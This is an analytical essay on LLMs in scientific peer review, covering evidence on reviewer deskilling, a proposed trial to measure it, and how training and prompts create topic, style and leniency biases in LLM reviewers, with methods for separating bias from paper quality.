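ICML's 2026 policy holds reviewers fully responsible for their reviews, whatever tools they use. This makes sense only if they can judge what the tools produce. Noticing that an LLM has overlooked the repeated patients takes the same skill as finding them without it. If AI drafting erodes that skill, a reviewer gets worse at catching the LLM's errors and so depends on it more. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) argues, without data, that this loop ends with researchers who have lost so much skill that they have no choice but to rely on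 AI-generated reviews.

The loop matters less for each paper as the LLM improves. Suppose a batch of papers contains 100 serious flaws, the LLM misses 20, and reviewers catch half of those. Ten flaws get through. If the reviewers' skill declines until they catch only a fifth, 16 get through. With a better LLM that misses only four, the same decline raises the number from two to about three.

Someone still has to measure how many flaws the LLM misses. Testers can do part of this by planting errors in papers, because they then know the answers. But questions such as whether a flaw matters require human judges, like the scientists who rated individual criticisms in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. A field would struggle to supply such judges if all its members had learned to review by editing LLM drafts.

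### Nobody has tested reviewers

The randomised experiments at ICML and ICLR were not designed to detect a change in skill, since neither asked reviewers to assess another paper afterwards without the LLM. Kim and colleagues write that the effects of AI help on expertise, good or bad, are not well understood in peer review. Their respondents mostly reported less effort and an unchanged sense of ownership, but reviewers may not notice that a skill they have stopped using is declining.

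Fan writes *Y* for the immediate output, such as the review, *K*₀ for what a person can do without the tool at the start, and *K*₁ for what the same person can do without it after a period of use. The effect on skill is the change Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀, compared with the change in people who worked without AI. Research on AI in reviewing has measured *Y*, not Δ*K*, and *Y* can improve while *K* falls.

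LLM use in reviewing is best documented in machine learning, but the field's leading conferences have published almost nothing on skill loss. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched titles and abstracts at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main computational linguistics venues from 2022 to 2025 and found no work on deskilling. Their keyword search could have missed papers that use other terms, and researchers in education and human-computer interaction publish on the subject elsewhere.

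### What people can do once the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the largest, people solved three easy fraction problems alone. About half then had GPT-5 in a sidebar for 11 more problems, with the solutions already loaded, so typing "answer?" was enough to get an answer. The others worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Among the 585 people in the analysis, those who had been given the AI solved 71% and the others 77%.

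An earlier version of the trial found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but probably exaggerated the harm. It excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and the AI could have helped weaker participants reach that minimum. A third trial, on reading comprehension, found a gap in the same direction.

People who asked the AI for answers did worst. They made up 61% of the AI group and solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who asked for hints or clarifications. The two groups had done about equally well on the opening problems. But people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the task.

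People who asked the chatbot for answers probably got less practice or got used to not trying, since fifteen minutes is too short to destroy anyone's knowledge of fractions. In the first trial, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and the control group skipped 11%, but the difference in the second trial could have been due to chance. Participants were not paid according to whether their answers were correct. For reviewing, the possible loss of persistence may be the more worrying result, because reviewers need persistence to read an appendix to the end.

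*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) also tested people on fractions and found no detectable harm from access to an AI. Its 704 participants practised on ten problems and then took a test alone. The assistant gave guidance by default and a complete answer only on request. People who had practised with it solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for those who had practised without any AI. The estimated odds of a correct answer were 0.80 times as high with AI, but the plausible range ran from 0.42 to 1.51, so the data are also consistent with a loss as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' bigger trial. The assistant's design may also have protected people, since fewer than 40% of those who had it without any further intervention ever asked for a complete answer.

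After each practice problem, some participants also received a short message that an LLM wrote from their chat record. It described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice about their understanding. Compared with AI users who received no messages, these participants had about half the odds of handing over a whole answer and 1.5 times the odds of getting a test problem right. The range for the second figure is 0.98 to 2.33, so the gain could be very small or zero. Awarding fewer points for answers obtained from the AI did not reliably help.

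The two groups with messages solved 67% and 64% of the test problems, about the same as people who had never had an AI, so the messages seem to have prevented a loss without improving on working alone. A reviewing tool could do something similar, such as pointing out that the reviewer asked it for a paper's weaknesses before she opened the appendix. But it would have less information to use, because people in the fraction trials saw the correct solution after every practice problem, while a reviewer at best sees what other reviewers noticed.

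The trial whose task was most like reviewing found a benefit from AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it, and let a randomly chosen part of the group use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points above the control group's 56.3% (0.28 standard deviations). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), and graders also gave higher ratings to these students' new essays, written without AI.

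The students mostly asked the AI to explain concepts, and they spent slightly less of their time writing and slightly more reading and searching. Students who had it write the essay for them got higher marks that day, but had no advantage on the essay they wrote alone a week later. Only 9% of the AI users worked this way, probably fewer than ten people, so that comparison is weak evidence. The main result is encouraging for a reviewer who asks an LLM to explain an unfamiliar method. It is weaker evidence about criticism, because the students had to understand a topic, not find faults in someone's work on it.

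Fan reviews other trials with a similar split. Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students a GPT-4 tutor for mathematics practice. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but in a later exam without the tutor they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice scores even more and did not detectably lower exam scores. Barcaui found that students with unrestricted chatbot access scored 11 percentage points lower than a control group on a surprise test 45 days later. Fan sees a strong possibility that the results depend on whether people do the thinking themselves. Fan does not consider this established yet, because researchers have randomised which tool people get but never how they use it.

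*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the design that a study of reviewers would need, because it tested the same people alone before and after. The 124 participants solved logic puzzles that required putting six objects in order. In the 20-minute middle phase, two of the three groups could ask the AI to reveal where one object belonged. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. All three groups improved on average. The number of correct objects per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the 0.18-point group and 1.32 in the 0.1-point group. The evidence for a difference between the group without AI and the 0.1-point group is weak (one-sided p < 0.10), and the difference was in speed, not final accuracy.

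Non-acquisition in reviewers would look the same, with every group improving but some improving less. Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help gained more, while the number of requests made no difference. That fits the advice to form one's own view of a paper first, although people who choose to keep trying may be better learners anyway.

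Most of these people used an AI for less than an hour. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) note in the literature review of *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that early studies found short-term differences on specific tasks but did not establish a persistent decline once the AI was taken away.

### Experts after long use

The colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) covers a much longer period. Maier and colleagues report that in it, after months of working with AI, experienced endoscopists found fewer adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in colonoscopies they did without it. Liu and colleagues place the study among largely correlational evidence, so other changes, perhaps in patients or workload, may explain some of the drop.

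The study is in some ways closer to AI-drafted reviewing than the trials are, because the doctors were already skilled, used the AI routinely in real work, and were looking for things that are easy to miss. But an endoscopist has moments to spot something on a moving image, while a reviewer has days and has to reason about a text. The result makes skill decay in expert reviewers plausible but gives no estimate of its size.

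However, Contractor and Reyes mention a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to judge the drafts and learn from them. Experienced reviewers who edit LLM drafts critically might benefit in the same way, while students who do the same might learn nothing.

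Competitive programming shows a similar split. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Practice that looked reliant on AI was associated with slower skill growth, except among users on the rosters of two elite contests, the ICPC and the IOI. The paper attributes this exception to the skill needed to qualify, which screens out people who used AI in place of practice. The data are observational, so talented people may have used AI differently from the start.

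Peer review has no comparable screen. According to Chen and colleagues, ICLR requires reviewers to have at least one accepted paper at a leading machine learning venue. A student can meet that requirement with a paper written with more experienced co-authors, and no one checks whether the student can find a flaw alone.

### What chairs and early-career researchers have noticed

In *Beyond Detection*, Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 area chairs and program chairs from AI and human-computer interaction conferences. Eleven of them described reviewing as a responsibility that includes mentoring and care for authors. One feared that people are "gradually losing their responsibility and care for peer review", and another thought AI was slowly taking away people's capacity for critical thinking. A third, a postdoctoral researcher, had seen reviewing stop being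 a place to learn. "First-year PhD students reviewed before, but usually under guidance", the researcher said, adding that the number of papers now made that kind of quality control impossible.

These are impressions from a small group, and the interviewees could not observe anyone's unaided ability. They could observe how reviewing is organised, and they blamed its problems more on the flood of submissions than on AI. In their view, overload came first and LLMs made its effects worse.

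*If you really want to know how AI is changing peer review* (2026) reports on interviews with a convenience sample of more than 150 early-career researchers across disciplines and countries. Their views mixed cautious optimism with scepticism, and they described both useful applications and misuse. The interviews covered attitudes and observed practice, so they can't show whether anyone has become a worse reviewer.

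### Can an LLM teach reviewing?

A beginner without a mentor might learn more with an LLM than without one. This is a serious reply to the worry about deskilling, because if the postdoctoral researcher is right that guidance has disappeared, many students would otherwise be reviewing alone.

Frontiers argues in *AI in peer review* that AI can help reviewers learn faster. It suggests, for example, that they ask AI for alternative interpretations of a result and judge whether these hold up, or practise on their own old manuscripts. As a publisher, Frontiers has a stake in efficient reviewing, and it presents no test of whether reviewers who follow this advice improve. But experiments elsewhere suggest that the idea can work. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and improved by almost one standard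 deviation on most measures. In another trial, with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues found that directive feedback led to more revision than prompts to reflect, which beginners often could not act on.

In the trial by Kumar and colleagues, the learner did the task and the AI commented. An LLM that drafts a review reverses these roles. A student could still use the same model as a tutor by writing her own critique first and then asking what she had missed, though she may not do so when a deadline is close.

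The other reply is that professors passed papers to their students long before LLMs, and ICMJE's guidance still lets a reviewer get help from a trainee. But those students get the practice, so the skill stays in the field even if the professor's own declines, whereas perhaps nobody gets the practice if the student delegates to an LLM.

Professors have long delegated reviews while still reading papers, designing studies and arguing with co-authors, which exercises most of the same skills. Using AI only to draft reviews may therefore do little harm to an expert's skill. The risk is greater if LLMs also take over the reading, the literature search and the writing, because experts would then get less of that other practice.

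### A study that would measure the effect

To measure Δ*K* in reviewers, researchers would need to recruit PhD students and experienced reviewers and test them first without AI. Each person would review several short manuscripts with planted flaws of varying difficulty, since human reviewers often miss planted errors even when they try. The score would count the flaws each reviewer found and the false criticisms they made. To cover the other skills, a panel of experts would judge how well each reviewer ranked the flaws, placed the work in its literature and answered a reply from the authors.

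The researchers would then randomly assign people to one of three groups for six months or a year. One group would review without an LLM, another would edit an LLM's draft, and the third would write a review alone and then receive an LLM's comments. All three would review manuscripts from past conferences, with the authors' consent, so that the experiment would not affect anyone's career.

Getting reviewers to comply would be the hardest part, given how many ICML reviewers broke the rules. Kim and colleagues suggest that conferences provide their own LLM tools, which could record prompts and outputs with the reviewers' consent. The researchers could then see whether someone in the drafting group had read the paper first, but reviewers could still use another chatbot. The tests should take place in a supervised room, as they did for Contractor and Reyes's students.

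At the end, everyone would review new manuscripts without AI, then do so again some months later. They would also try to correct an AI-drafted review that contained one false criticism and omitted one serious flaw. This second task would test the circularity directly by showing whether people who have relied on AI drafts become worse at checking them. A few weeks of unaided practice followed by another test would then show whether any decline was rustiness or a lasting loss of skill.

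The trial would need a manageable number of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, it needs about 16/*d*² people in each. The difference in Liu and colleagues' larger fraction trial was 0.2, which implies 400 people per group. Adjusting for scores on the first test multiplies this number by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between a person's first and last scores. If *r* is 0.6, 256 people per group are enough. Comparing three ways of working at two levels of experience takes six groups, or 1,536 people before allowing for dropouts. That is less than a tenth of ICML's reviewers in 2026.

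The comparison between the two AI groups would be most useful to conferences. If students who edit LLM drafts learn less than students who work alone, while those who get LLM comments afterwards learn as much or more, a conference could allow LLMs but require reviewers to file their own assessment first.

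## How does a model's training become a preference for some papers?

LLMs tend to give higher scores to text that is easy for them to predict, and what they can predict depends on their training data. This is the best-documented way for training to influence judgement, but most of the evidence comes from chat answers and summaries, not research papers. Preferences could also enter at several later points, including the human ratings that developers use for tuning and the wording of a reviewer's prompt.

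### Predictable text gets higher scores

Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words in a text. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, compared GPT-4's ratings of summaries with experts' ratings. The summaries GPT-4 gave top marks had lower perplexity than those experts gave top marks, and the summaries it marked down had higher perplexity. Stureborg and colleagues call this familiarity bias.

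*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka et al., 2024) had LLMs choose the better of two answers. Nearly every model favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and more strongly than people did. This may explain why LLMs overrate their own writing, since a model's own output is easy for it to predict.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested the idea on four families of open models. Judges supported answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more than answers from the others. On average, the judge gave each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of about 50% in answers from its own family and 25% in the others. When the researchers adjusted for this difference, the estimated family preference fell by 61%. It did not fall when they adjusted for blind human verdicts on which answer was better. Predictability may still not be the cause,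 because something else, such as shared formatting, could make an answer both predictable and appealing.

Human reviewers do not seem to share the preference for predictable text. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, measured the perplexity of the abstracts of 8,005 conference papers. Average human ratings rose very slightly with perplexity, and reviewers disagreed more about high-perplexity papers. Replacing words in abstracts with synonyms changed perplexity only a little, so perplexity depends on a paper's ideas as well as its phrasing. A preference for predictable text could therefore affect both which topics and which writing styles score well.

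### What next-word prediction rewards

In the first stage of training, next-token prediction, developers adjust the model to reduce its average loss,

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁)

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave 0.05 adds 3.0. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*, so a text whose tokens typically get a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

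The loss is an average over all the training text, so common subjects dominate it. If the text has 100 times as many words about image classification as about midwifery, the same per-word improvement in prediction lowers the average loss 100 times as much for image classification. After "we trained a neural network on chest", a model will put most of its probability on "X-rays". It will be worse at predicting what follows "we interviewed 23 midwives about". The X-ray paper on pneumonia would therefore be more predictable than an equally sound interview study.

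The formula does not measure quality, so it does not explain why a predictable paper should score higher. Perhaps clear writing is both more predictable and more deserving of praise, and models reward predictability even when it does not reflect clarity. The link between predictability and scores is well supported for short texts but still mostly inferred for whole papers.

### The published record and public reviews

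Human preferences shape the scientific literature before any model trains on it, because journals reject some papers and researchers cite some published papers far more than others. A model has many chances to learn the title of a paper that appears in 5,000 reference lists, while an uncited paper's title may appear only once in the training data.

This seems to affect the literature that LLMs recommend. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) recounts Algaba and colleagues' finding that reference lists written by LLMs strongly favour highly cited papers and prestigious venues. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) reports that several LLMs preferred papers that develop existing ideas over disruptive papers. However, it found no significant preference based on scholars' gender, race or country, so models do not inherit every human bias.

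Models' choices about Wikipedia sentences are a more direct sign that training text carries over into judgement. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) compares which sentences people and models choose as needing a citation. Compared with people, all but the smallest model more often chose sentences that Wikipedia editors had labelled "Citation needed", and two models did so over 25% more often.

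None of these tasks involves scoring a paper, so the effect of the published record on review scores is a conjecture. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, came a little closer by having an LLM write CVs for the invented authors they had used in a test of AI reviewing. The CVs differed greatly with the prestige of the author's university, which suggests that the model already associated prestige with achievement. But the CVs also reversed the real relationship between prestige and tenure, so the model was not simply copying the record.

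Some developers also tune models on reviews. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these systems, including one tuned on 79,000 expert reviews. Most public datasets of reviews come from conferences on machine learning and language processing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) notes that ICLR is a common source. ICLR's public reviews also cover rejected papers, while those from NeurIPS and ICML are mostly of accepted ones.

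Machine learning reviewers often ask for comparisons with earlier systems and for ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time. A model trained on their reviews might mark down an interview study for having neither. No experiment seems to have tested this. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* that GPT-5-mini agreed more with human reviewers in core areas such as reinforcement learning. But all the papers in the study came from machine learning conferences, and papers in core areas may just be easier to judge.

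It is also unclear how many peer reviews general-purpose chatbots were trained on. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) avoided GPT-5 in one experiment because it might have been trained on the reviews they wanted to compare it with.

### Tuning on human ratings

Next-word prediction produces a model that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then tune it on human ratings. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a reward *r* such that

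P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If two answers have equal rewards, there is a 50% chance that people prefer the first. If the first answer's reward is one point higher, the chance is 73%. Developers then adjust the LLM to produce answers with high rewards. If raters like encouragement, encouraging answers get higher rewards, whether or not the encouragement is deserved.

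LLM reviews tend to be generous. The reviews in *Gen-Review* (2025), a large dataset that GPT-4o wrote for ICLR submissions, have a strong positive bias. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-4o rated almost every ICLR paper between 6 and 7 out of 10, whatever human reviewers thought of its quality. Zhu's team told GPT-5-mini to scrutinise weaknesses as carefully as strengths, but it still inflated the ratings of weaker papers.

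It is less clear that tuning is responsible. Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 ICLR papers and had it act as area chair. It accepted 19.1% of the papers, while the conference had accepted 46.5%. If tuning had made the model agreeable in general, it should not have been so harsh in this role. None of these studies compared the same model before and after tuning, which would be a direct test.

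A model that prefers positive messages might favour some topics over others, whereas one that is equally generous to every paper would not. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that LLMs gave papers about failures and risks lower scores than papers that proposed new methods, even when human reviewers had scored them the same. They speculate that this happens because the models were tuned towards positive responses.

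Tuning might also hide a preference without removing it. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole-number rating a model outputs with a "soft" rating, the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. For example, a model might choose between 6 and 7, giving 7 a probability of 0.2 when an author is at one university and 0.3 when the author is at another. The soft ratings are 6.2 and 6.3, but the output is 6 both times.

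For accepted papers, one small model's whole-number ratings tied in 94% of comparisons between higher- and lower-ranked universities, but its soft ratings favoured the higher-ranked university in 68.6%. The researchers suggest that tuning masked the preference. Rounding is a simpler explanation, because it hides small differences whether or not the model has been tuned.

### The prompt and the training cut-off

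The evidence that prompts affect scores is stronger, because researchers can change the prompt and keep everything else the same. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that changing how the prompt presents the scoring scale, such as by using Roman numerals, shifted the scores of every model tested, though less for more capable models. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's ratings were highly sensitive to instructions about what stance to take as a reviewer.

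A rubric's criteria can also favour some topics. The UK's national research assessment scores rigour, originality and significance. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, suggests that health research may do poorly on such a rubric because robustness and benefit to society matter more than originality in much of the field. Thelwall also cites an experiment in which non-neutral prompt wording introduced a bias between research paradigms. Whoever writes the prompt is responsible for this kind of bias, and can remove it more easily than one that comes from training.

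A model's training text also stops at a cut-off date. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether LLMs could tell real references from invented ones, and most models flagged too many real papers published after their cut-off as invented. Reminding a model of its cut-off date helped, but mainly because the model then declined to answer. An LLM reviewer might similarly doubt that a recent dataset exists, or fault a paper for omitting an older method that the field has abandoned. The experiment covered only references, so any effect on review scores is conjecture.

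Testing for such a preference is hard because a model may know about a paper published after its training cut-off. Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could name who wrote 6 out of 10 such papers. Their titles and authors had reached the training text through preprints and news coverage. A new model tested on an old paper may also use work that came after the paper. Kim and colleagues had scientists rate individual criticisms from AI reviews, and nine of the criticisms relied on work that appeared after the preprint under review.

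### Why a topic gap does not prove bias

Whatever stage a preference comes from, it is only a bias if it differs from what the papers deserve. A score can be written as

score = *q* + *t* + *s* + *e*

where *q* is the paper's quality, *t* is topic bias, *s* is style bias and *e* is noise. Style bias covers features such as length and phrasing. For example, *MMReview* (2025) reports that LLMs scored longer manuscripts higher in a way that human scores did not match, and in *Review Arcade* (2026) superficial rewriting raised the overall score of 36% of papers.

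Suppose an LLM scores 1,000 papers on viruses half a point higher, on average, than 1,000 papers based on surveys. With so many papers, the noise nearly averages out, which leaves

gap = difference in *q* + difference in *t* + difference in *s*

The half point could be entirely quality, entirely bias or any mixture. More papers would not help.

Thelwall found a gap of this kind when two LLMs scored 73,489 health and life science articles, but avoids calling it a bias. Human experts in the UK's assessment also give lower average scores to some kinds of work, including qualitative research. Many of the differences remained among articles in the same journal, so journal selectivity can't fully explain them. But quality can still vary by topic within a journal, and the experts may be biased too, so neither comparison is enough to tell whether the LLMs are biased.

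In a study by Sharma and colleagues, LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR seemed especially lenient toward LLM-assisted papers, by 0.376 points. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, the extra leniency fell to 0.096 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.058). LLM-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and LLM-assisted papers were more often weak.

Awuni and colleagues found the same problem in a common measure of a judge's bias, which compares its support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers. By that measure, the Qwen judge looked strongly biased (0.160) and the Yi judge looked unbiased (−0.004). But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, which exaggerated the Qwen judge's bias and hid the Yi judge's. When the researchers instead compared different judges on the same family's answers, both biases were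 0.076.

### Tests that separate bias from quality

A counterfactual audit alters one feature of a paper and measures how the score changes. Because the rest of the paper stays the same, any consistent difference must come from that feature and not from the paper's quality. Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave nine models 252 ICLR papers and changed one thing about the author at a time, such as the university or the publication record. Howell's team combined 40 invented names and four universities with ten papers, repeated each combination 50 times and collected 402,500 responses across five prompts.

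Audits work well for author details, and fairly well for style if the rewriting doesn't change the content. They work badly for topic, because turning a virus paper into a survey paper, for example, changes more than the topic.

Li and colleagues paired papers on different topics that had the same human score. This is better than a raw comparison, but human scores are noisy. If each paper has three reviewers and the variances are those Cortes and Lawrence estimated for NeurIPS, about a quarter of any real quality difference between the two groups of papers would remain after matching. If papers about failures were truly one point weaker on average, an unbiased LLM would still score them about 0.25 points below their matches. Matching also treats human reviewers as the standard, so it cannot detect a bias that they share with the LLM.

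Thelwall had models score the same articles twice, once from the abstract and once from the full text, and found that the difference between the two scores varied by topic. For example, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave relatively higher scores to machine learning papers when it saw only the abstract. An article's quality doesn't depend on how much of it the model sees, so at least one of the two inputs must give biased scores. This bias doesn't necessarily come from training, because weaknesses may be harder to see in the abstracts of some fields, and an unbiased human who read only the abstract could make the same mistake.

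### Two models, one set of papers

Comparing two models' scores on the same papers also cancels out differences in quality, and this method works for topics. Suppose model A scores virus papers 0.4 points above survey papers, and model B scores them 0.1 points above. If the true difference in quality is *q*, model A's error is 0.4 − *q* and model B's is 0.1 − *q*. The difference between these errors is 0.3, whatever *q* is.

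| True quality gap | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 0.25 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| 0.1 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | +0.4 | +0.1 |

At least one model must be off by 0.15 or more. If the true gap is 0.25, halfway between the models' gaps, both are off by 0.15, and if it is any other value, one of them is off by more. We can't tell from this comparison which model has the larger error.

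Sampling noise weakens the conclusion a little. Suppose there are 100 papers on each topic, and the difference between the two models' scores varies from paper to paper with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the 0.3 is then 0.5 × √(2/100), or about 0.07. The true value could plausibly be as low as 0.16, in which case one of the models is off by at least 0.08.

The models may also use the scale differently. If model B keeps its scores within a narrow range, as GPT-4o did on ICLR papers, a real gap of 0.4 could shrink to 0.1 even if it has no topic preference. Researchers can reduce this problem by rescaling each model's scores to the same spread before comparing them.

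Thelwall's averages allow the same calculation with real data. Working from abstracts, GPT-OSS-120B scored articles in the journal *Viruses* 0.43 points above those in *Healthcare*, on a scale from 1 to 4. Google's Gemma 3 27B put the gap at 0.31. These gaps differ by 0.12, so at least one model must be off by at least about 0.06. But GPT-OSS-120B spread the 15 journals' averages over a wider range (0.48 points against 0.38), which probably explains much of the difference.

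The biggest limitation of comparing two models is that they can share a bias. If virus papers were really 0.2 points worse than survey papers, model A would be off by 0.6 and model B by 0.3, but the comparison would still show only the 0.3 difference between them. Familiarity may well be a shared bias, since Zhang and Evans found that five open models ranked papers by perplexity in almost the same order, with correlations of at least 0.93. If two models overrate predictable work by the same amount, comparing them will not reveal it.

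## Which topics and methods do LLM reviewers favour?

LLMs tend to score laboratory work on viruses, genes and cells above research that involves patients, students or surveys. Among machine learning papers, they have favoured applications over theory, and new methods over papers that expose failures. Human experts share some of these preferences, so only part of the pattern is evidence of bias. The best evidence comes from studies that compare LLMs with human reviewers of the same papers, but these are smaller or use older models, and nearly all cover machine learning conferences.

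### Viruses up, questionnaires down

Thelwall's study of health and life science articles is by far the largest test of topic preferences. It covers 73,489 articles published from 2020 to 2023 in the 15 largest life science journals of one publisher, MDPI. Thelwall sampled 5,000 articles at random from each journal, except one that had only 3,489. Two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, scored the articles from 1 to 4 on the rigour, originality and significance criteria of the UK's research assessment. Because scores vary between runs, each model scored every article five times and Thelwall averaged the results.

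To look for topics without choosing them in advance, Thelwall split the articles at the median score and counted how many titles and abstracts in each half contained each word. A chi-squared test estimates how often chance would produce a difference that large. If 10,000 words had nothing to do with the score, a 5% threshold would still flag about 500 of them by chance. Thelwall therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which makes the threshold strict enough that only a small share of the flagged words should be false alarms.

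These are some of the words that the test flagged in GPT-OSS-120B's scores, which came from titles and abstracts.

| Word | Share of articles above the median score | Share of articles below it |
|---|---|---|
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| gene | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| cells | 18.1% | 11.0% |
| mice | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| hospital | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% |

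The percentages imply that about three quarters of articles mentioning a questionnaire scored below the median, and about three quarters of those mentioning a virus scored above it. The pattern for "patients" is much weaker, as about 56% of articles mentioning them scored below the median.

Thelwall also sorted the articles into 25 groups with similar wording. The group on viruses scored highest, while the groups on Covid-19 and health scored lowest. Covid-19 is a viral disease, so subject alone can't explain the scores. The difference seems to be scale, with studies of molecules scoring high and studies of people scoring low. The phrase with the highest average score was "cryo-EM", a technique for imaging single molecules, and "dental students" was among the lowest.

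The strongest associations were with writing style. The word "we" appeared in 55.5% of the higher-scoring articles and 39.1% of the lower-scoring ones, while "objectives", a common heading in medical abstracts, appeared in 2.5% of the higher-scoring articles and 8.0% of the lower-scoring ones. This makes the topic results harder to interpret, because the test examines one word at a time. If molecular biologists more often write "here we show" and clinicians more often write under headings, the test can't separate the model's response to a subject from its response to how researchers in that subject write.

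### Comparisons within one journal

To rule out differences in how selective the journals are, Thelwall repeated the word test inside each one.

"Patients" still went with lower scores in six of the 15 journals, "students" in three and "questionnaire" in two, while "gene" and "mice" went with higher scores in four. Each test had at most 5,000 articles, so it could miss differences that the combined test would find. But the low count for "questionnaire" suggests that some of the overall gap came from differences between journals.

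Some of the low scores for patient research may reflect weak designs rather than its subject, which would be less worrying. Among the other recurring words, "retrospective" went with lower scores in six journals, "pilot" in four and "single-center" in three, whereas "national" and "regression" went with higher scores in four. Most experts would also trust a national study over a pilot at one hospital. The models did not mark down interview research everywhere, as "qualitative", "semi-structured" and "themes" each went with higher scores in one journal.

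For articles in the journal *Cancers*, Thelwall collected 30 scores each to reduce noise. Smaller-scale and more theoretical research scored higher, and research on patients or machine learning scored lower.

### Two models and two kinds of input

GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B gave high scores to mostly the same topics. They differed most clearly on viruses and genomes, which GPT-OSS-120B scored relatively higher, and on machine learning, which Gemma scored relatively higher. For example, "learning" appeared in 4.2% of the articles that Gemma scored relatively higher and in 2.0% of the others. At least one of the models must therefore be biased on these topics.

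Thelwall suggests that Google may have trained Gemma on more technical documents, or that GPT-OSS-120B has newer training text, in which LLMs have replaced older machine learning methods. Nobody has tested either idea. Articles that mention China also scored relatively higher with GPT-OSS-120B, perhaps for reasons unrelated to research.

The models also scored patient research somewhat lower, relative to other articles, when they read the full text instead of the abstract, as they would if a reviewer uploaded the PDF. The word "patients" appeared in 31.9% of the articles that Gemma scored relatively higher from the abstract and in 22.2% of the rest. The difference was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B but in the same direction. Gemma scored articles on soil and crops relatively higher from the full text.

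Reading the full text raised the average score GPT-OSS-120B gave by only 0.15 points. The increase for individual journals ranged from 0.10 points (*Diagnostics*) to 0.18 (*Foods*), and the gap between *Viruses* and *Healthcare* barely changed.

Thelwall's study is limited evidence of how an LLM would behave as a reviewer. The articles all came from one publisher and had already passed peer review, so the data include none of the rejected papers that a reviewer needs to recognise. Without expert scores for the same articles, Thelwall couldn't check either model against human judgement. The models only had to rate articles and write short reports, which is easier than checking an appendix or weighing an author's reply. Thelwall adds that larger models seem to differ less from one another, so the evidence of bias may be weaker for them. But larger models could agree because they share a bias.

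### Experts also mark down surveys

Expert scores from REF2021, the UK's last national research assessment, allow a rough comparison with human reviewers. An earlier study by Thelwall's group applied a similar word analysis to the scores of 122,331 journal articles and found that some words were associated with higher or lower scores in all 34 fields. First-person writing tended to score higher, and education and qualitative research tended to score lower. According to Thelwall, patient research and surveys also seem to get lower expert scores.

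Much of GPT-OSS-120B's scoring therefore resembles that of British experts, including the advantage for "we". This doesn't mean that the low scores are deserved, since Thelwall calls it "perhaps a philosophical question" whether the experts' lower scores for qualitative research are themselves a bias. But if a university replaced its experts with this model, its topic rankings might change less than the word table suggests.

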